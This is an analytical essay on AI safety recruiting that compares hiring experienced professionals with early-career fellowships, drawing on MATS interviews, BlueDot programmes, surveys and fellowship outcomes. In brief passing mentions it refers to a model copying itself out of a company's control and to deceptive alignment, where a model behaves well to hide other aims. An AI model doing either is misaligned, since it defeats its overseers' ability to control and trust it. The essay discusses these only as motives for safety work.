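# Should AI safety recruit experienced professionals rather than early-career fellows?

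## What MATS and BlueDot have said about the need for experienced people

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers study what happens inside AI models, test them for dangerous abilities and design controls meant to hold even when a model misbehaves. Policy people work on regulation, treaties and company practice. People in the field work on safety teams at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, or at small non-profits, universities, think tanks and government bodies like the UK AI Security Institute. The field is small. Dewi Erwan, chief executive of the training non-profit BlueDot Impact, put the number of people working full-time to make AI go well at "something like two to three thousand" in an interview BlueDot published in October 2026.

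Fellowships are a common way into AI safety. They are paid, mentored programmes, usually about three months long, in which people try out safety research or policy work. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, for example, pays $8,400 a month and gives fellows access to experienced researchers. Fellows tend to be young, but the format doesn't require it. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, a three-month programme on American AI policy, is open to people starting their careers and to professionals moving from neighbouring fields.

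Philanthropists pay for much of this. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, calls training programmes, mentorship, events and local groups "capacity-building", though most people in the field say "field-building". Its call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers projects that bring in people from professions outside computer science as well as projects for those already in the field.

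Field-builders disagree about whom to recruit next, and the debate is confusing partly because "senior" can mean two groups. Senior safety researchers have worked in AI safety long enough to set a research agenda and supervise others. Mid-career entrants are new to AI safety but have long experience in another field, such as machine learning, security, government or management. Senior safety researchers are scarce because the field is young, and nobody can recruit them from outside it. There are plenty of good engineers and managers elsewhere, but few have moved into AI safety. A drive to hire engineers out of banks might bring in many more mid-career entrants, but it would not add any senior safety researchers for some years.

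MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) and BlueDot have said more than most organisations about what the field needs. MATS runs a research fellowship built around mentors. BlueDot runs free online courses and has recently added grants and in-person programmes. Both matter to employers. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours asked 38 people running AI safety organisations how newcomers should build their skills, and its *Survey results* put BlueDot's courses first and MATS third among the programmes that came up repeatedly.

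### MATS's 2024 interviews

MATS's main statement on the question is *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, published in May 2024 and written by yams (a screen name), Jones and colleagues. Over the preceding winter and spring, they held 31 interviews of half an hour to two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts. Everyone spoke anonymously, and the study gives a distilled consensus without attributing views to any person or organisation, so a reader can't tell how many interviewees supported each finding or how strongly they disagreed.

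The study sorts researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiment and open new agendas; the study's examples include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez, run experiments quickly, learn from the results and run more, usually on an existing agenda. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers themselves, but do their best work as managers, organisers or communicators who make other people more productive. According to the study, these aren't strict classes, and they blur as people gain experience.

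They then ranked what each kind of organisation wanted.

| Type of organisation | Wanted first | Wanted second |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

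The large companies wanted *experienced* Iterators with a strong machine-learning background. Their safety teams had a long backlog of experiments, plus questions nobody had yet turned into experiments, and wanted people who could design and carry out a whole programme of work without stopping to write up each intermediate step. They also required very strong software skills, since a weak programmer can be overwhelmed by a company's codebase. The smallest organisations wanted Iterators with some experience, but not necessarily much. Most of these organisations had formed around one Connector's vision and had little use for a second. They were also short of money, and their founders could usually do the managing themselves.

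That changed as an organisation approached twenty people and needed someone to manage staff and projects. Amplifiers then became the top priority. Academics also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than the companies or small organisations did. The row for independent research has weaker support than the others because it was inferred from funders, who said they had plenty of talented applicants and would prefer more proposals on a few established directions.

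The types differ in how easily they can be hired from outside the field, which matters for the senior-first view. yams and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to hire a Connector from outside, because people get good at reasoning about AI safety mainly by spending a lot of time doing it. An Iterator from the general job market could still need six months or more of extra training. Amplifiers transfer most easily, because people learn to manage in ordinary jobs, and safety organisations had often hired managers with little prior exposure to the field. But too few managers were arriving from other professions, and too few technical staff were moving up into management, to meet the demand. yams and colleagues suggested either more outreach to professionals or management training for people who already care about AI safety.

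This study gives good reason to recruit mid-career entrants, especially managers. The case for experienced technical people is less clear, because the ranking doesn't separate Iterators who are senior safety researchers from those who are experienced machine-learning engineers new to safety. According to the study, almost all Iterators had first proved themselves in another field, often as fast-working engineers in industry or academia, but even inexperienced Iterators could contribute strongly to a team with a heavy load of experiments. Supporters of early-career fellowships can cite that last judgement as fairly as their opponents can cite the Iterators' earlier experience.

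The study began as a test of a claim close to the senior-first view. MATS had kept hearing that a lack of research leadership was the main thing holding AI safety back. It reported in a footnote that this was "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership capacity, and even there the ability to work with people often mattered more than big ideas. Several growing organisations said that research vision seemed to go with an unwillingness to compromise. They already had leaders with vision, so they looked first for people who could manage and cooperate. When asked whether the organisation could use another "big ideas" person, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people already had bad ones.

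That is qualified support, and only for recruiting experienced managers and experienced engineers or scientists who can run experiments alone. It doesn't cover policy. The authors spoke to policy experts but left governance organisations out of the analysis because they weren't confident they had enough data. Interviewees' predictions about future needs showed no consistent trend, and the authors presented their priorities as holding only at the time of writing. MATS conducted another 23 interviews at the end of 2025.

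MATS decided to weight its intake toward Iterators because they are comparatively easy to identify, train and place in existing organisations. It also decided to avoid selecting against Amplifiers, and to treat Connectors as people on a long residency, without pressing them for early results. This reasoning is partly about demand and partly about what a ten-week research programme can do. yams and colleagues wrote that the skills for useful work usually take years to build, so MATS does better by choosing applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there". A fellowship that selects this way is closer to a test and an introduction than to a training course, and the people it admits aren't beginners in the ordinary sense. MATS's choice of intake doesn't show which people the field lacks most, because a training organisation can sensibly leave the scarcest people to others if it has no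 good way of producing them.

When the study appeared, one reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A company that already has one will say none, and you can't tell from that answer whether the world needs more companies. A co-author replied that they had deliberately said little about the needs of organisations that didn't yet exist, which they thought depended on larger questions of strategy.

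The reply concedes most of the point. According to the study, small labs form around a Connector, so existing labs' hiring plans would hardly reflect the need for people who could found new ones. A new lab then hires Iterators. The low ranking of Connectors is therefore weak evidence against the value of senior safety researchers, who are the most likely to start a lab. It is still decent evidence about *aspiring* Connectors, more of whom were applying to MATS and similar programmes than employers wanted to hire. The findings on Iterators and Amplifiers are unaffected, because employers know whether they are short of engineers or managers.

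A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that the team considered management the most important role it was hiring for at the time, and doubted that large companies always put Iterators first. The author replied that many interviewees had asked for something like fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors, but that one manager makes room for five to ten further hires. By head count, the field mostly needed people who run experiments, but each missing manager could prevent several of them from being hired. I think this is the most useful point in the exchange, and it counts against recruiting only one group.

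### BlueDot's courses, grants and plans

BlueDot's own posts only partly place it on the senior-first side of this dispute, where it has often appeared. It asks for far more people, of many kinds, and does not seem to have claimed anywhere that experienced people are scarcer than early-career entrants.

In 2024 BlueDot Impact was raising $5 million to train "the world's most influential decision-makers", including policymakers and people in technology companies, which sounds like a senior audience. In the same appeal, it also promised a platform for the hundred or so student groups that ran their own versions of its courses. BlueDot reported that 5% of the people who took the January 2022 course on AI alignment were working on AI safety when they started, and that 37% were in what it considered impactful safety roles two years later. It offered no comparison group, and people who sign up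 for such a course may well have been heading into the field anyway.

BlueDot Impact interviewed more than 50 experts before its 2025 course plan. The topics it listed were how soon dangerous AI might arrive, how much it would cost to control, how fast it would spread to bad actors, whether it would favour attack or defence, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. Unlike MATS's study, none of this bears on whether a lab should hire a graduate or an experienced professional. BlueDot drew a strategy of "defence in depth" from the interviews, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. The layers range from preventing dangerous models from being trained, through detecting and constraining what models do, to helping society withstand attacks and adapt to change.

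Each layer needs its own specialists, and BlueDot's list includes treaty negotiators, chip security experts, interpretability researchers, crisis responders, economists and philosophers. BlueDot wanted "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers". Several of these are jobs people seldom hold before their thirties, and a three-month fellowship is too short to teach someone to negotiate a treaty. A supporter of mid-career recruiting could use the list to argue for it, though BlueDot didn't make that argument itself.

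In a post about a "startup studio" for new projects, BlueDot Impact counted about 2,000 people working full-time on AI safety and said the figure should reach 100,000 by 2030, a fiftyfold increase. By Erwan's estimate of October 2026, nearly all of that growth has yet to happen. BlueDot didn't break the target down by age or experience, or explain how it arrived at it. To grow to anything like that size, the field would have to recruit from every group it could find.

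BlueDot stated its clearest preference for experience when describing its startup studio. It was "targeting serial entrepreneurs rather than junior talent" to found new organisations, because it believed past success best predicts future success. Its strategy course had already attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million. But this preference applied to founders, and the studio's first project was a stockpile of protective equipment for pandemics. Even there, BlueDot wanted bright generalists as co-founders and early employees, alongside subject experts.

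In 2026, BlueDot Impact published *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on conversations with hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The managers had trouble finding people who cared deeply about AI risk and could own and lead work without much supervision. BlueDot says such people can already point to good work, which may mean a long career or just "a few impressive projects". A 23-year-old with two excellent projects therefore meets the standard. Twenty years of management experience isn't enough for someone who can't say why AI might be dangerous.

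In March 2026, BlueDot was designing a scheme for people with a strong track record who were ready to leave their careers. BlueDot Impact's *The Bridge* identifies the field's biggest bottleneck as "getting the right people to go all-in", which is a claim about commitment more than age. BlueDot now offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for such moves. It has awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*. Applicants must show recent, concrete action and some evidence of ability, but they don't need a conventional background in AI safety or a minimum number of years at work. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a PhD, which it considers an indirect route for most people.

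The largest share of BlueDot Impact's grant money goes to career grants, though BlueDot doesn't say how many of the 84 recipients were leaving long careers. Its *Grants* also lists 1,359 "rapid grants" for running a project or testing an idea, worth $4.3 million, or roughly $3,200 each. It lists another 19 seed grants for new organisations and 11 for journalists and other creators.

BlueDot's newest programmes sort people by what they know about AI safety. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* describes the Deep Field Fellowship as a way to gain years of "context", the field's word for familiarity with its ideas, people and disputes. The fellowship lasts eight weeks in San Francisco, with flights, housing and food covered. It is for anyone who has decided to work on AI full-time and is new to the field or knows only one part of it. A new graduate and a former head of engineering could both qualify,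 because both could lack this context.

BlueDot set out its current strategy in September 2026 in a post called "What we're building at BlueDot", subtitled "The most important problems still need owners". BlueDot Impact's *About us* summarises the aim as making sure that the most important problems in AI safety and biosecurity have "capable owners", meaning people who take responsibility for a problem and get it solved. This again sets a standard of ability and initiative. Erwan's idea of where to look is just as mixed. As a mentor at MATS, he has invited fellows to design projects that win over a particular group of talented people, and MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* gives elite military units, product managers at fast-growing startups and winners of mathematics olympiads as examples.

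## The case for recruiting experienced people

MATS consulted employers again at the end of 2025, and their answers were closer to the senior-first view than in 2024. John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise newcomers and that this shortage limits how many newcomers they can take on.

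MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, think tanks and government bodies. Teichman did every interview himself and wrote up his impressions without counting answers. Fewer interviews covered governance than technical work. The interviews are good evidence that employers feel this shortage, but not of how large it is.

### Supervisors and managers

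A senior safety researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of the mentoring drops. When everyone senior at an organisation has reached that limit, nobody has time to supervise another junior hire, even if a funder would pay the salary. So the organisation looks for people who can choose their own projects and contribute right away. These are mostly experienced researchers, who are scarce for the same reason supervisors are. Promising juniors don't get hired, so they don't gain the experience that would let them supervise others later.

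Scarce supervision makes organisations want experienced people, but it also makes them afraid of hiring mistakes. Interviewees trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a researcher whose judgement they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. This favours former fellows, whose mentors can vouch for them, over mid-career entrants, whose referees all work in another field.

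Some larger organisations, however, had enough senior staff to supervise more people but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount, so more experienced applicants wouldn't have helped them.

MATS's 2024 study includes an estimate that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 further hires. If the manager gets credit for about half of the team's output, the manager is "worth" 2.5 to 5 employees. That half is a rough, unmeasured way of sharing credit. Hiring a manager adds the work of all 5 to 10 researchers if they couldn't have joined otherwise, but much less if the organisation would have coped without one. The estimate also assumes that the organisation can find that many researchers once the manager arrives. If it can find only three, the manager is worth 1.5 employees by the same rule.

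The author also noted that many organisations promote managers from their own staff. Promoting a researcher loses one researcher's work but makes room for 5 to 10 others, a net gain of 4 to 9. Hiring an outside manager keeps that researcher doing research, so where an insider is willing and able to manage, the outsider's advantage is about one researcher's work, plus or minus any difference in how well the two manage. An outsider is worth far more where no such insider exists, which may be common. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says in 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* that people who care about AI safety generally want to do research rather than manage it.

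Besides managing people, the missing supervisors judge whether a question is worth asking and whether a project is the right size. MATS's interviewees called this judgment research taste, and Teichman thought it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop. Mid-career entrants don't arrive with it, so hiring them could ease the shortage of senior safety researchers but wouldn't directly fix it. According to Kidd, good research managers needn't be great researchers, and former project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well. If they take over planning, deadlines and personnel problems, each senior researcher may have time to guide a few more juniors. How many more depends on how much of supervision is management, and MATS's interviews give no figure for that.

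### Which kinds of experience are scarce

Large AI companies separate safety research from the engineering that puts its results into products. Engineers on the product side have to reduce a model's harmful outputs without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS, this takes senior software skills that people usually build over years in industry, and people outside the companies can't study the work. Experienced engineers also get more out of AI coding tools, because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. But the companies mostly fill these safety jobs with engineers they already employ, so field-builders can do little except encourage good engineers to take ordinary jobs at the companies. The interviews also don't show that the safety jobs go unfilled.

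The evidence on security is better. AI companies have to stop spies from stealing their models, and may one day have to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver of Coefficient Giving identified five neglected problems of this kind and estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on them, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time workers. Chaver put mid-career security engineers first among the people this work lacks, especially those from leading AI companies, the largest cloud providers or national security. Chaver described the investigation as relatively shallow, and reached the totals by listing organisations and estimating how many people at each did relevant work.

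There is also good reason to prefer experienced people for security roles. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* says most people can learn what they need about AI much faster than they can learn security, because the AI knowledge is mostly conceptual, while thinking like an attacker takes long practice. The guide advises experienced security people to start applying for jobs straight away, and finds the greatest demand in infrastructure, hardware and verification (checking that companies and countries keep to agreements about AI). It also says the field has far more junior than senior people.

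Job advertisements offer weaker support for the same view. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted the skill labels on three years of advertisements from 80,000 Hours' job board. Information security appeared on 48.7% of the 645 advertisements from AI companies, ahead of software engineering at 39.2% and research at 37.1%. Across the whole board, information security appeared on 18.7%. An advertisement shows that a company wants a skill, but not that it struggles to find it, and Zurek's labels don't record seniority. The claim that *experienced* security people are scarce therefore still depends on the judgement of Chaver and 80,000 Hours.

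Sources on policy work agree that government experience is scarce but disagree about how much of it a person needs. MATS's interviewees met technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how policy gets made. People learn much of this only by working in government. GovAI's autumn 2026 job notice, *Talent Program Manager*, listed policy advisers among the experienced people the field most needs, along with research supervisors, research managers, and leads for operations and communications. GovAI wrote that such people often lack context and a clear way into the field, and it is considering a visitor programme for senior professionals. Funders have wanted experienced people for years. In *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, Hazell (2023) described twelve kinds of people he hoped would apply for Open Philanthropy's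 career grants, including Washington policy veterans and anyone with ten or more years of professional experience and strong management skills.

But the 38 leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2025 set a lower bar. They named policy experience among the hardest things to find, yet one to three years of it seemed to be plenty, and a person can have that by 26. MATS's own remedy is to place people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which suits early-career entrants. The evidence supports recruiting people with government experience more than recruiting senior people.

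Governments have shortages too. A 2026 job notice from CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards and testing, used a special hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". The lower of its two grades required one year of specialised technical experience at a set level, and the higher required experience leading technical teams. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that experts in testing and evaluation are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in industry. If pay is causing the shortage, introducing more experienced people to AI safety won't do much to fix it.

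The evidence for recruiting experienced people is broadest in management and operations. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* draws on two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grant-maker, in which organisations had most trouble hiring chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations and senior managers of programmes or people. The need is likely to grow with the field. One non-profit planned to go from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. In Zurek's data, 52.4% of the 349 advertisements for leadership roles listed management skills, 35.5% listed operations and 8.6% listed research. Zurek thought senior jobs were probably under-represented, since organisations fill many of them without advertising. Kidd said that someone who has managed and grown a team of more than 30 could make a big difference at a leading organisation even without much direct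 experience of AI.

### A route for mid-career professionals

Fellowships may be the wrong way to recruit experienced people. Someone with a mortgage and a good salary has to leave their job and give up much of their pay for about three months, with no promise of work afterwards. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, posted in 2026, suggests that organisers instead choose people by their track record and invite them directly, without an application. The guests would do some reading and attend a short workshop on several kinds of AI risk, because different risks motivate different people. Those who decided to change careers would get a transition grant, such as BlueDot's. Organisers would then match them with advisers or a co-founder who knows the field, to help them start or run something.

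The proposal is modelled on Praxis, an event for champion debaters. Its organisers searched competition results for the best debaters of the past decade, sent them reading and gave them two days of talks and discussion. The organisers are now helping those who became interested apply for jobs. The proposal doesn't report how many have found work in AI safety. Praxis is also a better test of inviting people than of recruiting mid-career professionals, because champion debaters may have no management experience.

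A commenter doubted that the field should remove every obstacle, because giving up time and money shows commitment, and organisers can't tell who is committed before a workshop. They accepted that family duties can stop committed people too, but still thought such tests underrated. They also disagreed with the proposal's claim that a week of reading and a weekend workshop would give newcomers reasonable context. That might be enough for someone in operations, but most newcomers need longer, and need help, to learn to see the problem as others in the field do.

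The worry about commitment is reasonable, but a long unpaid transition is a poor test of it because it also selects for savings and free evenings. Funders can use a less demanding test, as BlueDot does when it asks applicants for transition grants to show recent, concrete action. The doubt about whether newcomers know the field well enough is harder to answer, because the proposal steers them towards founding and leading organisations, where mistakes about the field do the most damage.

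### Why employers turn experienced applicants away

Job advertisements in AI safety attract hundreds of applicants, which suggests that experienced people are not simply scarce. In 2026, two people trying to move into the field interviewed 18 experienced professionals attempting the same move, along with 7 organisation leaders and talent practitioners. The professionals averaged about 15 years of experience, in areas such as technology, law, government and health care. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and a hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates a round who looked ready to advance. Even so, some posts stayed open for months.

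One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, which was more than this person would have expected for a more senior job in another industry. Seven of the professionals could no longer justify the effort.

Employers had reasons to be careful. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled because they prioritised well and thought independently. This is also a reason to worry about inviting people based on their track records.

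These interviews can't show how often any of this happens. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the interviewers' earlier article about problems in hiring, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. They also didn't compare the professionals with younger applicants, who are also unlikely to be accepted. GovAI's fellowship, for example, accepts about 0.5% of applicants.

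Nick (2026) raised the same puzzle in a forum discussion, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asking why strong candidates couldn't find work in a field that kept asking for more people. Conor Barnes, who runs 80,000 Hours' job board, answered that applicants with excellent credentials often lack context or the particular skills a job needs, and that organisations often lack the management capacity to absorb more staff. Nick replied that this meant the field was short of managers, so funders should pay for middle management and training. Another participant, drawing on many conversations with mid-career people, thought employers overrated time spent inside the community, where a couple of years could count for more than much longer experience of more responsible work elsewhere.

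Experienced applicants may lack something they need, or employers may fail to recognise what they have. 80,000 Hours defends requiring context on AI safety for senior roles, because a chief operating officer's decisions depend on the organisation's view of AI risk. For example, a team that thinks humanity could be extinct within ten years will budget differently from an ordinary charity. Small, busy teams also have little time to teach newcomers. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges a "chicken and egg" problem, since employers want proof of good judgement about AI safety and outsiders have few chances to provide it.

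The interviews give the rival diagnosis some support. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to screen for values but tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Knowing the community's vocabulary is a poor measure of caring about the problem, and a candidate can learn it to pass. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. A public-health official with more than 20 years' experience, who commented on the interviews, had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety. The official objected that public-health work often means tackling new problems with too little information and too few resources.

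Both diagnoses can be true, but of different jobs. Field-builders who train generalists for AI safety distinguish "hard" operations, such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft" operations, such as managing programmes or finding talent. An experienced accountant can do the accounts without knowing the field's disputes, so an employer who rejects one for lack of context is probably making a mistake. The head of a fellowship, however, needs to know the field to decide which mentors and projects matter. The same field-builders reported that advertisements for non-research jobs often draw hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the core requirements, which include context. They chose to train ambitious junior people for the soft roles, so a shortage of generalists isn't necessarily a reason to recruit experienced ones.

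Chief operating officers and other senior managers need both long experience and knowledge of AI safety. An organisation can teach an experienced manager about the field, or wait for a well-informed junior to gain experience. In an earlier, smaller round of interviews, several people who run organisations thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks, while the judgement that senior jobs require takes years to develop. One organisation said a senior professional it hired to deal with outside institutions, who had no background in AI safety, learned enough within weeks and made a large difference. This is only one case, and a grant-maker has warned that some senior jobs take much longer to learn. But if the estimate of weeks is even roughly right for managers, recruiting them from other fields is a much quicker way to fill these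 posts, as long as someone on the team has time to teach them.

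## The case for early-career fellowships

AI safety can't hire its missing supervisors from other industries, so it has to train them, and several of its current leaders started out as fellows. Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, gives the fullest recent defence of training programmes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal argues that many of the people larger safety organisations are now hiring for research and policy would do more good by founding or joining organisations that train others. Bergal has a stake in this, because the team funds MATS, BlueDot, Constellation and 80,000 Hours, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

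### The multiplier argument

Suppose someone can spend a few months either doing safety research or persuading an equally able friend to make a career of it. The friend may work on the problem for decades, so persuading them nearly doubles what the first person achieves in a lifetime. This argument holds only if the research given up isn't exceptionally valuable and people of similar ability can be persuaded. Bergal has evidence about persuasion, but admits to having no rigorous way to compare the value of training people with the value of direct work.

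As a rough rule, recruiting is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *T* is greater than *t*, where *p* is the chance that the effort makes the difference, *q* is the recruit's ability relative to the recruiter's, *T* is the working time the field gains, and *t* is the time the recruiter spends. Spending six months to recruit an equally able person with 30 working years ahead of them is worthwhile if *p* is above 1 in 60. If the same person would have joined a year later anyway, the field gains only one year, and *p* has to be above 1 in 2. So a lot depends on whether programmes recruit people who would otherwise never have joined the field, or only get them to join sooner.

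80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* applies the argument to BlueDot, whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses raised each of those people's chances of joining the field by ten percentage points, BlueDot's seven staff can take credit for nearly 100 careers. The ten points are an assumption, but even one point would mean about ten careers for at most 35 years of staff time since 2021, which would still be worthwhile if the careers last.

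This argument applies equally well to a 45-year-old security engineer, who has fewer working years left than a student but may be much more useful at first. So the case for early-career recruiting needs some evidence that students and recent graduates are easier to influence.

### What the funder's survey found

Bergal's team looked for that evidence in 2020 and 2023 by surveying people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In 2023 the team asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation the team funded. A university group appeared in 25% of answers, 80,000 Hours in 20% and effective altruism conferences in 12%. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS.

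These results are much stronger evidence for student groups and careers advice than for fellowships. But MATS was very new. Its first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023, had only about 160 alumni in total, so it is unlikely to have shaped many of the careers in the survey. Bergal says the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022 and shouldn't be taken as a guide to what works best now.

The team also found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and people who knew who was running the survey may have had its grantees in mind. It surveyed only people who had stayed, or looked likely to. Someone who spent a year in a university group and then went into banking wouldn't appear, so the survey can't show how often these programmes succeed. Still, the results make it hard to believe that career choices are too chaotic to influence, and Bergal mainly wanted to show that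 they can be influenced.

### How a fellow becomes an employer

Marius Hobbhahn is the best example of a fellowship producing a leader. He told Bergal that someone handed him Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, *Superintelligence*, in his first week at university in 2015. He went on to a master's degree and a PhD in machine learning, and in 2022 a grant let him do safety research on the side. He paused the PhD to join MATS in early 2023. There he decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide different aims, and that nobody was building tests for it. He founded Apollo Research to build them and still runs it.

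Hobbhahn says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", which gave him time to develop an agenda and run experiments, and introduced him to his first colleagues. He also credits his grants, the people who encouraged him and Apollo's initial funders. Because he had already been preparing for more than seven years, his story shows how much a fellowship can do for someone who is nearly ready, but it isn't evidence that three months can turn a beginner into a research leader.

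Other fellows have started organisations. Constellation says that fellows from its Astra programme co-founded the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. MATS says that 10% of its 631 alumni have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active, and that alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives in all. As well as creating jobs, a founder who starts a lab becomes a supervisor, which eases the shortage of mentors.

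Kidd took another route to seniority. He joined the MATS pilot during a physics PhD, sent an organiser a document on how to improve the programme, and has co-led it since late 2022. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Bergal that MATS looked "at the very least competitive" with Redwood's own approach as a way of getting more safety research done. Bergal chose these people and calls the selection cherry-picked. Their accounts show that fellowships can produce senior people, but they don't show how often this happens.

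### Who the fellows are

These fellows are less junior than the debate implies. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said the median MATS fellow was 27. About 20% had no bachelor's degree, most of them undergraduates, and about 15% already had a PhD. The youngest was 18 and the oldest somewhere between 55 and 60. Many fellows are still students, but often advanced ones. In a review of the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues found that 48% of its 63 fellows were studying for a degree, including PhD students.

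Fellowships are also competitive. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis of its selection process, reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 of them, or 5.7%, received offers. The applicants seem to be getting more qualified. In MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. Kidd said fellows with research experience do much better on average, which favors recruiting experienced professionals. But he also thought young people had a good chance of being unusually skilled with the newest AI tools, because they had used them constantly.

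The Anthropic Fellows Program is even harder to classify as a program for either early-career or experienced people. When Anthropic launched it for an intake of 10 to 15 people in early 2025, it said the program focused on helping mid-career technical professionals move into safety, though anyone could apply. More than 200 people have since taken part, and Anthropic does not require a PhD or machine learning experience. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the engineering school's careers office, recommends the program to recent or soon-to-be graduates.

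Bergal's post lists both retreats for promising university students and San Francisco Bay Area programmes for mid-career professionals among the projects worth starting. MATS has opened a Residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers, including a track for professors and senior industry researchers who want to redirect their work towards safety. According to MATS, the Residency will take up to 30 people a year. The MATS fellowship is still roughly twelve times as large, with three cohorts of about 120 fellows each planned for 2026.

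### What fellows do afterwards

Most fellows from the best-known programmes go on to work in AI safety, although each programme counts them differently.

| Programme | Working in AI safety afterwards | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% | Alumni who finished before 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | More than 35% | Past fellows who joined Anthropic itself for full-time safety work |
| Constellation's Astra | More than 80% | The first cohort only |

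Anthropic's figure is a minimum, since the company says it has helped many more fellows find safety jobs elsewhere. The MATS figure has slipped a little from the 80% that MATS reported in spring 2026 for people who had finished before 2025. The 2025 graduates may just have had less time to find work, or there may be fewer openings for them.

Kidd said the MATS figure for alumni "working in AI safety" also includes independent researchers living on grants. In a 2024 MATS survey of 72 alumni, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, so more than a third of those working in alignment had no employer. Some independent research is excellent, but these people hadn't yet shown that an organisation would pay for their work.

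A more serious weakness is the lack of a comparison group. People who want to work on AI safety enough to apply, and who get through a selection process that rejects 94% of applicants, might well have entered the field without help. Hazell, the grant-maker who listed the people he wanted in AI governance, told Bergal that a career grant and GovAI's fellowship made him useful much sooner, but that he would probably have got there eventually. For Hobbhahn, the fellowship seems to have created something new. Under the multiplier argument, his case could be worth decades and Hazell's perhaps a year or two, but each counts as one success in the table.

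MATS could learn more about whether its fellowship changes careers by tracking the applicants it nearly accepted. For summer 2026, its mentors ranked 189 applicants they might take, of whom 126 got offers and 63 ended up on the waiting list. The mentors preferred those who got offers, but the two groups may be fairly similar. In an overview of the same selection analysis, MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, depending on the cohort. If most of the waitlisted applicants are working in AI safety two years from now, the fellowship probably isn't changing many careers. If few are, its supporters will have much better evidence than they have today.

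For now, alumni's own reports are the best clue to what fellowships add. MATS surveyed 123 of its alumni in 2025. Thirty-two credited the program with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Those who replied were probably more successful and engaged than other alumni. Still, much of the benefit they describe is help in being noticed and trusted, and some of that help disadvantages equally good applicants who lack a well-known mentor.

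### Too many researchers?

Fellowships mostly train researchers, while employers are also short of managers, operations staff and policy people. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that the field will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for all other roles. One policy fellowship received thousands of applications in a single round, but when its organisers advertised for someone to help run it, only a few qualified people applied.

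This problem comes more from what programmes teach than from whom they admit, and some are correcting it. MATS now has a track for founders and field-builders, as well as tracks for policy and biosecurity. A fellowship can help a capable graduate start running programmes, though it can't give them ten years of management experience.

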